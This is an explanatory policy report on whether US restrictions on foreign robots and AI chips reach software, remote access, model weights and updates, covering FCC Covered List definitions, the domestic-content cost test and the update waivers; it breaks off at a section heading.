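# Do AI hardware trade restrictions reach software, remote access and know-how?

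## What hardware restrictions are and how to judge them

Governments restrict trade in robots and artificial intelligence (AI) chips with two legal instruments. An import ban stops foreign goods from entering a country or going on sale there. An export control requires a government licence to send goods, software or technology to certain countries or users, or for certain uses. The United States uses both. Since July 2026 its communications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), has refused to approve new models of most foreign-produced mobile robots. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required licences for advanced AI chips going to China.

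Each instrument applies when a physical object is about to cross a border or reach a shop. Much of what makes the object useful or dangerous travels separately, often later, so a restriction can stop every shipment and still miss it. Examples are software updates, computing power rented over a network, the weights of a trained AI model (the numbers it learned in training), and an engineer's advice.

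### Opposite aims

An import ban of this kind tries to take away a foreign maker's access to devices inside the country. The FCC's fact sheet on the robot listing (2026) gives two risks from the security agencies' findings. The first is cybersecurity, because networked robots collect data that a hostile government could use to watch Americans, and an outsider could take control of the machines. The second is dependence on a foreign supply chain. A flaw that came to light in early 2026 exposed the cameras, microphones and home maps of thousands of household robots to remote intruders, according to a summary by the law firm K&L Gates, *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026).

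A measure meant to limit exposure can succeed even if Chinese firms make just as many robots, of the same quality. Barclays put China's share of humanoid deployments in 2025 at around 85%. In ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026), an Associated Press story, the Morningstar analyst Kangyuxiao Li expected the ban to make no material difference to the pace of Chinese development.

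An export control is meant to keep a rival from gaining some capability or, failing that, to delay it. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists first among the rationales for the chip controls the wish to "choke off China's access to the future of AI". CNAS (2023), another Washington think tank, described the goal as keeping the largest possible lead over China. American officials are worried about the computing that a chip's owner will do with it, above all the training of advanced AI models with military and commercial uses.

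The same loophole, such as a network connection that the law leaves open, therefore does different harm in the two cases. A robot in an American hospital that still takes commands from its maker's server abroad poses all of the risk that the ban should have removed, and one such robot in a sensitive building may be enough to do serious harm. With chips, the harm depends on quantity. A Chinese laboratory gains very little from renting a handful of restricted chips in Malaysia for a week, but it can train a leading model if it rents tens of thousands for months, so the US rule on remote access applies only above a set amount of computing.

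Closing the connection also has different side effects for robots and chips. A robot that no longer gets its maker's updates keeps any security flaws it had when they stopped. A chip without updates may run slightly worse, which serves the purpose of the control if the chip is in a rival's data centre.

### What comes with a robot and with a chip

The G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, for example, ships with firmware, the stored software that runs its hardware directly. CIIRC's *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, a page from an institute of the Czech Technical University in Prague, lists the robot's equipment based on Unitree's own materials: a depth camera, a laser scanner, four microphones, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, and support for over-the-air updates. After import, once the buyer connects the robot to a network, it can exchange data with servers the buyer does not run.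 *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), a security study of the G1, found persistent connections that sent audio, visual, spatial and motor data to outside servers without the owner's explicit consent.

Some of Unitree's robot dogs came with a third-party cloud "tunnel", a service that lets people other than the buyer reach the machine remotely. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that John Moolenaar, chair of the House China committee, called this an intentional breach of national security. Unitree answered that hackers had illegally obtained the service's management key, and that newer models were unaffected.

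Makers can also repair robots through software updates. After researchers published a method for taking over whole fleets of Unitree robots, the company told customers that it had finished most of the fixes and would send them out as updates, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. The maker or its agents may stay involved for years by also supplying spare parts, diagnosing faults and helping to teach the robot tasks.

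Nvidia designs its H200 AI chip in California, a foundry in Taiwan fabricates it, other firms package and test it, and a server maker mounts it on a board. A data centre then installs it, often with thousands of others. Many users rent time on the chip remotely, perhaps from another continent, which also gives them the use of its firmware and drivers, programming tools, the operator's cloud software and sometimes a trained model. Technicians replace failed parts, and specialists make the thousands of chips work as one machine. In guidance of 31 May, BIS (2026) told bona fide data centre operators that the guidance did not require them to stop using, storing or servicing advanced chips "until further notice", which suggests that BIS thinks it could require this later.

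With a robot, the services follow the hardware. With a chip they can replace it, since a renter gets everything except the object that the export control stops. Each channel leaves something different in place when a restriction misses it:

| Channel | Open under an import ban | Open under an export control |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware and later updates | The maker can change how the robot behaves after sale, and can also mend its flaws | The rival's chips keep receiving fixes and gaining speed |
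| Cloud services and rented computing | The robot goes on sending data to foreign servers and taking commands from them | The rival computes on chips that it never imports |
| Model weights | A robot built at home can run a model from abroad | The rival copies the finished product of the chips |
| Repair and spare parts | Foreign technicians keep access to the devices | Chips already abroad last longer |
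| Expert help and know-how | Little harm, and perhaps a gain, if foreign engineers teach domestic firms | The rival learns to make or use advanced chips itself |

### How the FCC and BIS systems work

The FCC regulates robots through its authority over radio. Most electronic devices need an FCC equipment authorization before anyone may import, market or sell them in the United States. The FCC's *Approval Guide* says the purpose is to keep devices from causing harmful interference. For some products, the responsible company arranges the tests and declares conformity itself. Others need certification, for which an FCC-recognised laboratory tests a sample and the maker files the results with an outside certification body, which issues the grant and enters it in an FCC database. Under the rules in eCFR's *Equipment Authorization Procedures*, a grant also covers later units identical to the sample,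 so the maker needs approval once per model, not for each shipment. Equipment on the FCC's Covered List cannot obtain authorization by either procedure, so new models on the list cannot be imported. The list contains equipment and services that national security authorities have judged an unacceptable risk. The FCC must add whatever those authorities determine and cannot add anything on its own initiative. Older grants stay valid, so importers can still bring in models that were already approved. A foreign producer with a new robot can ask the Department of War for a conditional approval, which exempts a device or a class of devices.

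BIS regulates transactions. Under the Export Administration Regulations, an exporter must establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do, such as financing a weapons project, according to BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*. The Commerce Control List classifies the item, and a country chart shows whether that class needs a licence for that destination. Most commercial exports don't need one, according to BIS's *Commerce Control List Classification*. If a licence is required, the exporter looks for an exception and, if none fits, applies. BIS then decides under a review policy, which can matter as much as the licence requirement. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The regulations also apply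 to re-exports and to some foreign products made with American technology. They cover software and technology as well as physical goods, but not most software and technology that is publicly available. Renting raised a separate difficulty because the chip never goes to the renter, and CNAS was already listing cloud access among the unresolved problems in 2023.

BIS issued its first broad controls on advanced chips on 7 October 2022 and revised them a year later. The FCC had traditionally listed particular companies (Morrison Foerster, *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, 2026), but in December 2025 it began to list whole categories of foreign-produced equipment. It started with drones, then added home routers in March 2026 and robots and power inverters on 28 July. The BIS rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to keep companies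 from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing controls.

### How to judge a restriction

A verdict on any of these measures needs six steps, and the order matters, because the aim decides which gaps are serious.

1. State the aim in terms that an outcome could contradict. "National security" is too loose. "Fewer cameras in American homes that a foreign firm can reach" will do.
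2. List the channels by which the thing that worries the government could still arrive or leave.
3. Ask of each channel whether the law covers it. Small technical terms often settle this. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how the first chip controls leaned too heavily on interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. Manufacturers could understate the figure, or sell chips whose speed someone could adjust after the sale. The rule also underestimated what a developer could do with large numbers of weaker chips, a wasteful method that worked.
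4. Ask whether anyone can enforce the law there. Somebody has to be able to notice a violation, prove who committed it and impose a penalty that hurts. A customs officer can open a crate. No officer stands between a server and a robot that downloads an update, and a data centre may not know who ultimately owns its customer.
5. Check the installed base, meaning the devices already sold and in use when the restriction begins. The FCC's robot listing leaves them alone, so on its first day Americans had as many foreign robots in their homes as the day before.
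6. Count the cost and find out who bears it. Li, the Morningstar analyst, expects the robot ban to protect American developers from price competition. If it does, buyers pay for the protection.

### Three meanings of "effective"

The natural test of an import ban is how much it reduces exposure, meaning the number and location of devices in use that a foreign maker or an intruder can read data from, control or switch off. Import figures are a poor guide to this because sales of new models can fall to zero while old ones stay connected for years. The place of manufacture doesn't determine exposure either, since an American robot with the same flaw as the household robots of early 2026 would have let the same intruders in.

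The test of an export control is delayed capability, the time between when a rival would have reached some level without the control and when it actually does. The first date is a guess, and much of the dispute over chip controls is about that guess. In September 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from the chipmaker SMIC, well beyond the 14/16-nanometre threshold at which the controls had tried to hold Chinese manufacturing. CSIS treats the phone as the most dramatic sign that Washington had underestimated Chinese workarounds. The phone is good evidence that the controls did not stop that chip, but it cannot show how much sooner, or in what numbers, such chips would have come without them.

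Either instrument may also serve to build a domestic industry. It succeeds if home producers come to make the goods in volume, at prices buyers will pay, and could carry on if the protection ended. The exemption procedure for the robot listing includes this aim. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that applicants for conditional approval must give figures for their additional hiring, new American factory space and planned investment, then report every quarter against the plan. These figures are only promises, and American makers are starting from low volumes. The research firm Omdia, cited by ABC News, counted roughly 15,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025. Unitree and its Chinese competitor AGIBOT each shipped more than 5,000, while Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or less.

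These goals can conflict. Sidley points out that the robot listing depends entirely on where the hardware comes from, although its definition of a robot mentions software and model weights. A company could therefore build a robot in the United States from mostly American parts, load it with foreign software and avoid the ban. That would help domestic industry but might leave exposure unchanged. The ban can also hurt the industry it is meant to help. Nvidia's humanoid reference design of June 2026 uses a Unitree body, and an Omdia analyst warned that such collaborations could suffer. Sales of H200 chips to China bring American companies revenue, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* observes that they also give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have, and so a better chance of building frontier models.

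## Checking which robots and robot software an import ban covers

The robot ban is one line in the FCC's Covered List, and its reach depends on two terms. "Advanced robotic device" defines the kind of machine covered, and "foreign-produced" determines which of those machines the FCC must refuse to authorize. *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), the FCC's 28 July public notice that created the entry, takes both definitions unchanged from a national security determination that a group of federal agencies convened by the White House had sent to the FCC the day before.

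The maker applies these definitions to its own product. An applicant for an equipment authorization must certify that the device is not on the list, and a company that certifies this falsely can lose the authorizations it already holds, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

### Which machines count

A machine has to meet all four parts of the definition. The fullest restatement is in Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026):

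1. It can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground.
2. It operates at a distance from a human operator or supervisor, on command, in response to sensor data, or both. A robot that a person steers remotely counts as much as one that steers itself.
3. It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) together with any docking station. A 3-pound robot vacuum with a 2-pound dock is over the limit.
4. It contains a sensor that can perceive its surroundings, a component that can connect it to a network at 200 kilobits per second or more in either direction, and software that controls its navigation, movement, data collection or remote command.

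The connection speed requirement is easy to meet. Bluetooth is fast enough, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC robot ban covers any ground robot over 4.4 pounds*, and K&L Gates notes that wired connections count too. A maker that wants to stay outside the definition would more or less have to omit the network connection.

The second part raised some doubt about whether the listing covers automated guided vehicles, the driverless carts that follow fixed paths through warehouses. In early August, K&L Gates thought it might not. The FCC updated its guidance on 20 August, and Crowell & Moring now tells warehouse operators that the carts may be covered even if they only follow a set path.

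The ban covers software whether it runs on the robot or on a distant server, including firmware and the weights of AI models. A maker therefore cannot avoid the ban by moving the robot's control software to a data centre. It also cannot easily avoid the ban by shipping a robot without software for the buyer to program, because the robot needs firmware to drive its motors.

The exclusions take out some large groups of machines:

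- connected vehicles of any weight, and vehicles that run only on rails
- drones, which have their own entry on the list, and underwater vehicles
- medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration regulates, including surgical robots, artificial limbs and powered wheelchairs
- fixed robots for industrial or medical use

Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* gives the detailed wording of the last exclusion, which names the common types of factory arm. The same arm is covered if it is mounted on a mobile base. Morrison Foerster advises caution with nominally fixed machines that can be repositioned.

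The exclusion of fixed arms is hard to explain on security grounds. A Chinese welding arm in an American car plant may have a camera and a network connection, and its maker may be able to stop it remotely. An intruder could do less with it than with a robot that moves around, but it could still leak data or halt a production line.

### Where software drops out

Once a machine counts as an advanced robotic device, whether the ban applies depends only on its hardware. The FCC's authority is also based on equipment. The law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) explains that products need FCC authorization because they emit radio-frequency energy, deliberately or as a by-product. A file of navigation code or model weights emits nothing, so a Chinese company does not need FCC authorization to sell one to an American robot maker or publish it for anyone to download. The Covered List can include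 software, and has included anti-virus products from the Russian company Kaspersky since July 2024, but its robot entry covers only devices.

A maker seeking an exemption through conditional approval must state where the robot's design and onboard software come from, according to Sidley. A German company that builds its robots in Germany would therefore have to disclose any Chinese code in them in its application.

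### The test for "foreign-produced"

The FCC treats every robot as foreign-produced unless it meets the Buy American standard for a "domestic end product", which federal agencies apply to their own purchases. To qualify under *25.101 General*, the robot must be manufactured in the United States, and domestic components must account for more than 65% of the cost of all its components.

The threshold rises to 75% for items delivered from 2029. K&L Gates gives 70%, citing the FCC's FAQ, but the figure is 75% in both the regulation and a 20 August notice in which the FCC (2026) applied the same clause to power inverters.

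The meaning of "foreign" on the Covered List varies by product. For routers, the ban applies if any major stage of production, including design and development, took place abroad. A robot can be designed abroad and still fall outside the ban. The drone entry also covers critical components, while a robot's motor or battery sold on its own needs no exemption. Drones that meet the Buy American standard have an exception that ends in January 2028. Robots that meet the standard are outside the listing, and Sidley notes that this status does not expire.

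An invented parts list for a delivery robot, assembled in the United States, shows how the cost condition works:

| Component | Made in | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computer board | United States | $2,700 |
| Frame and body | United States | $1,900 |
| Motors and gearboxes | United States | $1,700 |
| Battery pack | Japan | $1,500 |
| Laser scanner | China | $1,100 |
| Cameras | Germany | $600 |
| Radio module | Taiwan | $300 |
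| Wiring | Unknown | $200 |
| Total | | $10,000 |

The American parts cost $6,300, or 63% of the total. That share must exceed 65%, so the robot counts as foreign-produced, even though only 11% of its parts by cost come from China. The wiring counts as foreign because its origin is unknown, and such parts generally do, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). If the maker finds records showing that the wiring is American, the share rises to exactly 65%, which is still not enough. If the maker also switches to American cameras at the same price, the share reaches 71%, which is enough only until the end of 2028.

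Parts from allies count as foreign. The Pentagon's version of the procurement rule, however, gives credit for components from partner countries. Under that version, the original list would reach 84% because its Japanese and German parts would count. Sidley warns manufacturers not to confuse the two versions.

Whether a robot counts as domestic depends on the prices of its parts as well as their origins. If the Chinese supplier cuts the price of the scanner from $1,100 to $700, the total falls to $9,600 and the American share rises to 65.6%. The robot then counts as domestic, even though it contains the same Chinese scanner. A discount on the American motors would lower the American share.

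The procurement clause's timing also fits awkwardly with the FCC's system. The clause's thresholds depend on the year of delivery, whereas the FCC approves a model once and the maker can then sell identical units for years. The clause leaves open whether a model that passed with 68% in 2028 must pass again at 75% for units delivered in 2029.

### The dispute over off-the-shelf goods

Most of the money at stake in the test may depend on one sentence of the procurement clause. The government has waived the component condition for "acquisitions" of commercially available off-the-shelf items (broadly, goods already sold in quantity on the open market). Morrison Foerster reads the waiver as covering the robot listing. If that is right, a company could import every part of a popular robot from Shenzhen, assemble it in Texas and sell it freely, as long as the work in Texas counts as manufacture.

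The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the ban, takes the opposite view in *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots?* (2026). It argues that only an acquisition triggers the waiver, while the Covered List governs import, marketing and sale. It also wants start-ups to face the same sourcing rule as companies whose robots are already on the market.

The think tank is probably right. A maker needs authorization before it can sell a new model, so the model cannot have sold in quantity when the maker applies, and it is hard to see how it would count as off-the-shelf at that point. K&L Gates reports that the FCC's guidance exempts a device only if its American components pass 65%. When the FCC defined foreign-produced inverters in August, it wrote out both conditions and mentioned no waiver. None of this is a ruling on robots, and in August the think tank was still asking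 the FCC to confirm its reading. A company that relied on the waiver would be taking a large risk.

### Four robots

The ban clearly covers a new humanoid from a Chinese factory, because the robot meets every part of the definition and its maker builds it abroad. Morrison Foerster thinks conditional approval is highly unlikely for any product that relies heavily on a Chinese supply chain.

American dealers can keep selling the Unitree G1, including units not yet built, because the model already had its authorization on 28 July 2026. Sidley points out that a robot that was finished but still awaiting authorization that day is not protected. The G1 keeps its protection only if its hardware stays the same. Hardware changes need a waiver, but the FCC has already waived its rules for certain software updates until at least 2029.

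Suppose a company in Ohio builds delivery robots with 70% American parts by cost and runs them on navigation software from a Chinese supplier. These robots are domestic end products, so they need the ordinary FCC authorization but no exemption. The supplier can keep updating the software and running its cloud service. The result would be the same if the Ohio company had a Chinese owner. Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* makes a similar point about a robot that a foreign company designs but produces in the United States.

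The last company designs its robot in California, writes all the software there and pays a contractor in Malaysia to build it. The robot is foreign-produced regardless of the company's nationality. The company could apply for conditional approval, as the Swedish company Husqvarna did successfully for four robot lawn mowers in September 2026, according to Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals*.

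If the aim is to reduce exposure to hostile control, the last two results are backwards. The Ohio robot needs no exemption even though it may be controlled by a server in China, while the Californian robot is barred even though its code and update server are American. The listing better fits its other stated aim of reducing dependence on foreign supply, since a factory in Malaysia is a foreign dependency whoever owns the design.

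### Parts from named companies

On 22 July 2026, six days before the robot listing, the FCC adopted its *Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Under this order, the FCC will not authorize a device that contains a "logic-bearing hardware component" from a company named on the Covered List if it would have had to refuse the same device from that company.

The term "logic-bearing" covers nearly all electronics. Wiley's *FCC Expands Covered List Prohibitions to Devices with Certain Logic-Bearing Hardware Components* (2026) quotes the main part of the definition, which includes any physical component that uses digital techniques and timing signals faster than 9,000 cycles per second. An ordinary processor runs at billions of cycles per second. "Dumb" parts that process no data, such as brackets and gears, are exempt.

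The second half of the rule narrows it considerably. The Covered List bars telecommunications equipment from Huawei, so a telecommunications device with a chip from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon cannot get an authorization either. Whether the rule also bars a robot with the same chip depends on whether a Huawei robot would count as telecommunications equipment. The list bars equipment from Hikvision, the Chinese camera maker, only for certain uses, such as securing government buildings, and the ban on its components has the same limit.

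The rule took effect on 13 October, and within about a week the FCC had used it against two products with HiSilicon parts. It applies only to companies named on the list and their subsidiaries and affiliates. The category entries for drones, routers, inverters and robots do not trigger it. Unitree is not on the 28 July list, so an American robot maker could buy a control board from Unitree and lose only a few points of domestic content. Even for the named companies, it may be difficult to find out which parts count. Wiley notes that there is no central list of the entities whose components trigger the ban.

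The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank that wants tighter rules, objects that thousands of authorized devices with parts from listed companies remain installed across the country. The component rule does not cover them because it applies only to new applications.

The same FCC document proposes that the agency refuse to authorize any device that includes software or firmware from a named company, and that applicants submit a signed inventory of their software. If the FCC adopts this, approval of a robot will depend partly on who wrote its code. The Ohio company would still get its authorization unless its Chinese supplier were on the list.

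### A rule that bans software by origin

The United States already restricts car software according to who made it. The Commerce Department's connected vehicle rule of January 2025 applies to products with a link to China or Russia. Sidley describes the rule as the closest existing analogue to the robot listing, which borrows from the rule to define a robot. The rule's software prohibitions begin with model year 2027, and its connectivity hardware prohibitions begin with model year 2030.

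The rule covers software for the system that connects a car to the outside world and the system that drives it automatically. If a company under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction designed, developed, made or supplied that software, no one may import or sell a car that contains it, even if the car was assembled in Michigan.

As Commerce published it, the rule leaves out three kinds of code:

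- Firmware, meaning software written for a particular piece of hardware mainly to control it and communicate with it.
- Open-source software, unless someone has modified it for proprietary purposes and kept the changes private.
- Software that already existed before 17 March 2026, as long as no company under Chinese or Russian control maintains or alters it after that date.

The most interesting exception for robots is the one for older code, which lets a manufacturer keep software it has already bought but requires it to end the supplier's continuing access. Much of the danger comes from that access. Under a similar rule, the Ohio company could keep its existing Chinese navigation software if it took over the maintenance itself, but it could not accept new updates from the supplier.

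The other exceptions would leave gaps. Firmware in a motor controller or a radio module can do a lot of damage, but the car rule does not cover it. The robot listing mentions firmware in its definition but applies regardless of where the firmware comes from. Neither approach would keep Chinese firmware out of an American-built robot. A regulator could reasonably decide either way on whether the open-source exception covers published model weights, because the exception depends on source code that people can read, and weights are long tables of numbers.

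As of August 2026, neither the connected-vehicle rule nor the robot listing covered heavy self-driving trucks from China. Commerce's definition of a connected vehicle includes only vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, and the robot listing excludes connected vehicles of any weight. Commerce had said it intended to deal with commercial vehicles separately.

A rule about the origin of software also takes longer to bring in. A carmaker has to trace who wrote each relevant program, often through several layers of suppliers, and then replace any the rule prohibits. Commerce gave the industry until model year 2027 to do this. The FCC listed robots with immediate effect, which was feasible partly because a factory's location is much easier to document than who wrote the code.

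### Category, company or security test

The listing treats robots from Japan the same as robots from China. The Foundation for American Innovation defends this breadth on security grounds, arguing that mobile robots continuously monitor homes and factories, take commands over a network and can physically act on their surroundings. A law that kept their data in the United States would address only the data risk, and only if the robots had no hidden channel to the manufacturer. The manufacturer could still withhold updates, switch the robots off or take control of them. The think tank also thinks acting now would be far cheaper than replacing millions of robots later.

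The industrial argument for a ban is that no American company has good reason to invest in a cheap, open humanoid while subsidised Chinese robots undercut it. US researchers and start-ups overwhelmingly use Unitree's robots because, the think tank writes, no other humanoid with an open development platform is on sale. On this argument, protecting the market would give an "American Unitree" the customers it needs.

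The security argument for banning Chinese robots is good, but it is much weaker for Japanese or German ones. The think tank largely accepts this and interprets the inclusion of every foreign country as a sign that the Department of War had industrial policy in mind.

The Disruptive Competition Project's *A Tailored Approach to Meet National Security Objectives* (2026), from a blog of the technology industry association CCIA, asks why a trusted manufacturer in Japan, Taiwan or Mexico should face the same restriction as ZTE, a Chinese company that the government has specifically found to be a risk. It calls for the FCC to target countries, companies and technologies with identifiable risks, and it objects that the agency can add whole categories without public consultation. CCIA's researchers estimate that all the place-of-production listings will cost about $4.4 billion over five years. CCIA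 is an interested party, and its estimate comes to less than $0.9 billion a year across drones, routers, inverters and robots, which is not a huge sum for the American economy. Its better argument is that a narrower rule could provide most of the same security at a much lower cost.

Companies on a list can try to evade it by changing names, working through affiliates or selling under someone else's brand. In October 2025 the FCC had to clarify what "produced by" means so that listed firms could not escape through rebranding or partial manufacture. A category entry avoids this problem. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) also describes it as "brutally fast, flexible and hard to judicially unwind", which is an advantage for officials but not for importers. A rule by country, like the one for cars, falls between the two approaches. It spares allies and doesn't require the government to name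 each new Chinese manufacturer, but someone still has to establish who controls the supplier.

A security test would ignore a robot's origin. Examiners would check what data the robot sends and where, who can install new software on it, and whether an outsider can take control. This comes closest to measuring exposure, and it would catch a badly secured American robot, which the present listing lets through. The conditional approval process is not such a test, and K&L Gates sees it more as a framework of manufacturing commitments than as a technical audit.

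Testing has serious limits, though. Examiners can find a flaw but can hardly prove that no hidden channel exists, and the maker can change a robot's behaviour with an update the day after it passes. Testing also doesn't protect against a foreign maker that stops supplying updates or parts. If exposure were the only concern, a sensible rule would probably combine a test with limits on who may supply and update the software, with much less emphasis on where the motors come from.

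## Software updates for robots already approved

Manufacturers can still send new software to robots that the FCC has already approved. An update can fix a security flaw or change what a robot does with its cameras and motors, and the owner may not notice either change.

### How an update reaches a robot

Details differ between makers, but a well-designed over-the-air update works roughly like this:

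1. The maker's engineers write the new software and compile it into a file.
2. The maker computes a fingerprint of the file, which would come out differently if anyone altered a single bit, and signs it with a private key. This key is a secret number that should never leave the company.
3. The robot contacts the maker's server every so often, reports its current version and downloads the file if there is a newer one.
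4. The robot checks the signature with a matching public key, which the factory stored in its memory. A public key can verify signatures but cannot produce them.
5. If the signature is valid, the robot installs the file, usually in a spare part of its memory so that it can return to the old version if the new one fails to start.

An update's signature shows that the holder of the key approved the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not what the software does. A patch for the robot's Bluetooth code and a version that sends camera footage to a new address both pass the check if the same key signed them. Whoever can repair the robot through updates can therefore also change what it does, unless somebody else reads the code first.

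An intruder who controls only the server has less power. They could withhold updates, or offer an old version with a known flaw to robots that accept downgrades, but could not install new software without the key. A thief with only the key could sign an update but would need a way to deliver it. The maker has both the key and the server, and may not need an update at all, because many robots take commands and settings from the maker's cloud service in normal use, and these don't usually go through the firmware check.

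American radio rules give makers another reason to lock their devices. Wi-Fi and Bluetooth equipment must have security features that stop unauthorized parties from modifying its software, as the FCC notes in *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), the July order that also introduced the ban on parts from named companies. The same features can prevent owners from running different software.

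The order also cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Synacktiv of an Android app for DJI's drones. Synacktiv found that the app contacted a server and waited for a file that could trigger a forced update or the installation of new software on the user's phone. The passage the FCC quotes doesn't report that anyone used this capability to do harm.

### How the FCC came to block security patches

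An FCC authorization describes a device as the laboratory tested it. A maker that later alters the device can often keep the authorization by treating the alteration as a permissive change. Two classes of permissive change matter here. A Class I change does not degrade the characteristics that the maker reported when it got the authorization, and generally needs no filing. A Class II change degrades them, but the device must still meet the FCC's minimum standards. For example, an update that made a robot's Wi-Fi radio leak slightly more energy into neighbouring channels, but within the legal limit, would be a Class II change. The maker has to file test results for a Class II change and wait for an acknowledgement before it markets the modified device.

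These classes are based on radio performance. An update that sends a robot's video to a different country may leave every figure in the laboratory's report unchanged, so it could be Class I and need no filing. How closely an FCC engineer would examine an update therefore has little to do with whether it poses the dangers that worry the security agencies.

In October 2025 the FCC excluded equipment on the Covered List from both kinds of change, following the Secure Equipment Act of 2021, which forbids it to review or approve applications for listed equipment. The FCC regards a Class I change as "approved by rule", so it counted even a change that needs no paperwork as an approval. At the time, the list consisted of equipment and services from particular companies. The rule took effect on 26 December, according to the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications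 Supply Chain* (2025). By then the FCC had added every new foreign-produced drone to the list, though it later made some exceptions. Drones that Americans already owned had also become covered equipment, so their makers could no longer lawfully patch them.

This lasted almost four weeks. On 5 January 2026, DJI told the FCC that a blanket prohibition would keep users from getting data security and flight safety updates, and would make American airspace less safe. A trade association of vehicle suppliers, MEMA, asked for an explicit exclusion for routine over-the-air updates, including those that carmakers use in recalls. The FCC chose temporary waivers instead:

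| Equipment | Added to the list | First waiver | First end date | Current end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones and their critical components | 22 December 2025 | 21 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2029 |
| Home routers | 23 March 2026 | 23 March 2026 | 1 March 2027 | 1 January 2029 |
| Robots and power inverters | 28 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2029 |

All of the current waivers last at least until their stated dates. The drone and router waivers covered only Class I changes until 8 May, when the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) added Class II changes to software and firmware.

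According to Tom's Hardware's *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made drones and routers* (2026), the FCC wanted closer oversight of risky equipment, but stopping updates could make millions of devices in use less secure over time. Paganini (2026), in *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*, more bluntly calls blocked security patches "a stupid outcome".

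His argument is hard to dispute. A ban on updates restrains makers that obey the FCC, and those are mostly the makers whose patches are worth having. A rule on permissive changes would hardly deter a company that meant to sabotage its robots for a hostile government. The best argument for the ban is that it would give the FCC a violation to punish if someone caught a suspicious update. That has some value, but probably much less than the patches.

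### What the robot waiver allows

The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) permits software and firmware updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers". These include all updates that keep a device working, such as security patches and changes that make it compatible with a new operating system. The waiver applies only to robots authorized before the 28 July listing.

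The condition about harm is vague, and for Class I updates the maker decides whether its own update meets it. A fix for a flaw in the robot's login procedure is plainly allowed. An update that lets a warehouse robot climb stairs is harder to justify, since the robot worked without it, although the maker might argue that the new version also falls less often. Model weights count as software under the robot definition, so a maker can presumably replace them to correct dangerous behaviour, but it is unclear whether the maker can also replace them to make the robot more skilful. An update that secretly collected more data would fail the condition, but the FCC would be unlikely to find out, because the maker files nothing with it for a Class I change.

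The waiver does not cover hardware changes or new models, as noted in *FCC adds foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices*, an analysis by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. A maker that finds a flaw in a chip can work around it in software, if possible, but cannot put a better chip in the units it continues to sell.

Companies named on the Covered List face a stricter rule. Since the July order, they must apply for a new certification to modify any device, even one that is not itself covered. The FCC did not extend this rule to companies whose products are on the list only because of where those products are made. Unitree is not named on the list, so it can send a Class I update to a G1 humanoid without telling the FCC.

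### The first exception for hardware

Manufacturers replace parts for routine reasons, such as a supplier discontinuing a radio chip or a factory closing. Such replacements became a problem for routers within two months of the listing. AT&T asked for permission to let its suppliers make two types of necessary hardware change, and in May the FCC (2026) granted it for one year. AT&T had stressed that the changes would not improve the routers or alter their functions, that nobody would sell the changed routers as a new model, and that no foreign part would replace an American one. Similar waivers followed in June.

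The first waiver for robots went to Intel on 22 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *FCC Grants Intel One-Year Waiver for Specified AGVs at U.S. Semiconductor Facilities* (2026), Intel had petitioned six days earlier about the automated guided vehicles that carry materials around its American chip factories. It had used the vehicles for more than 20 years and had found no proven domestic alternative that met its requirements. Replacing them would take years. Intel wasn't sure the listing covered the vehicles, so it asked for relief as a precaution.

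The waiver lets Intel use, maintain and modify, for a year, the vehicles named in its petition. The FCC wanted to avoid "potential disruptions in the availability of domestic semiconductor manufacturing services", as quoted in Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026). A security measure intended partly to reduce dependence on foreign supply had therefore threatened, at least in principle, one of the few American companies that make advanced chips. The speed of the decision is encouraging for Intel, but it is weaker evidence of how a small warehouse operator would fare, since few petitioners can argue that a refusal would affect the national chip supply.

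The FCC has proposed a general rule for such cases. A maker could swap one component for another in the same place if this reduced harm to consumers without adding capability, and if the device remained the same product on the market. The maker could not replace an American part with a foreign one. One proposed limit would restrict the relief to equipment listed because of its producer, which would exclude robots. But the FCC introduces the limits as applying to equipment listed because of where it is produced, so this looks like a drafting mistake.

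The July order also bars a maker from getting a drone approved as a domestic product and later switching to so many foreign parts that it no longer qualifies. The same reasoning should apply to an American robot that passed the 65% test.

### What researchers found in the robots

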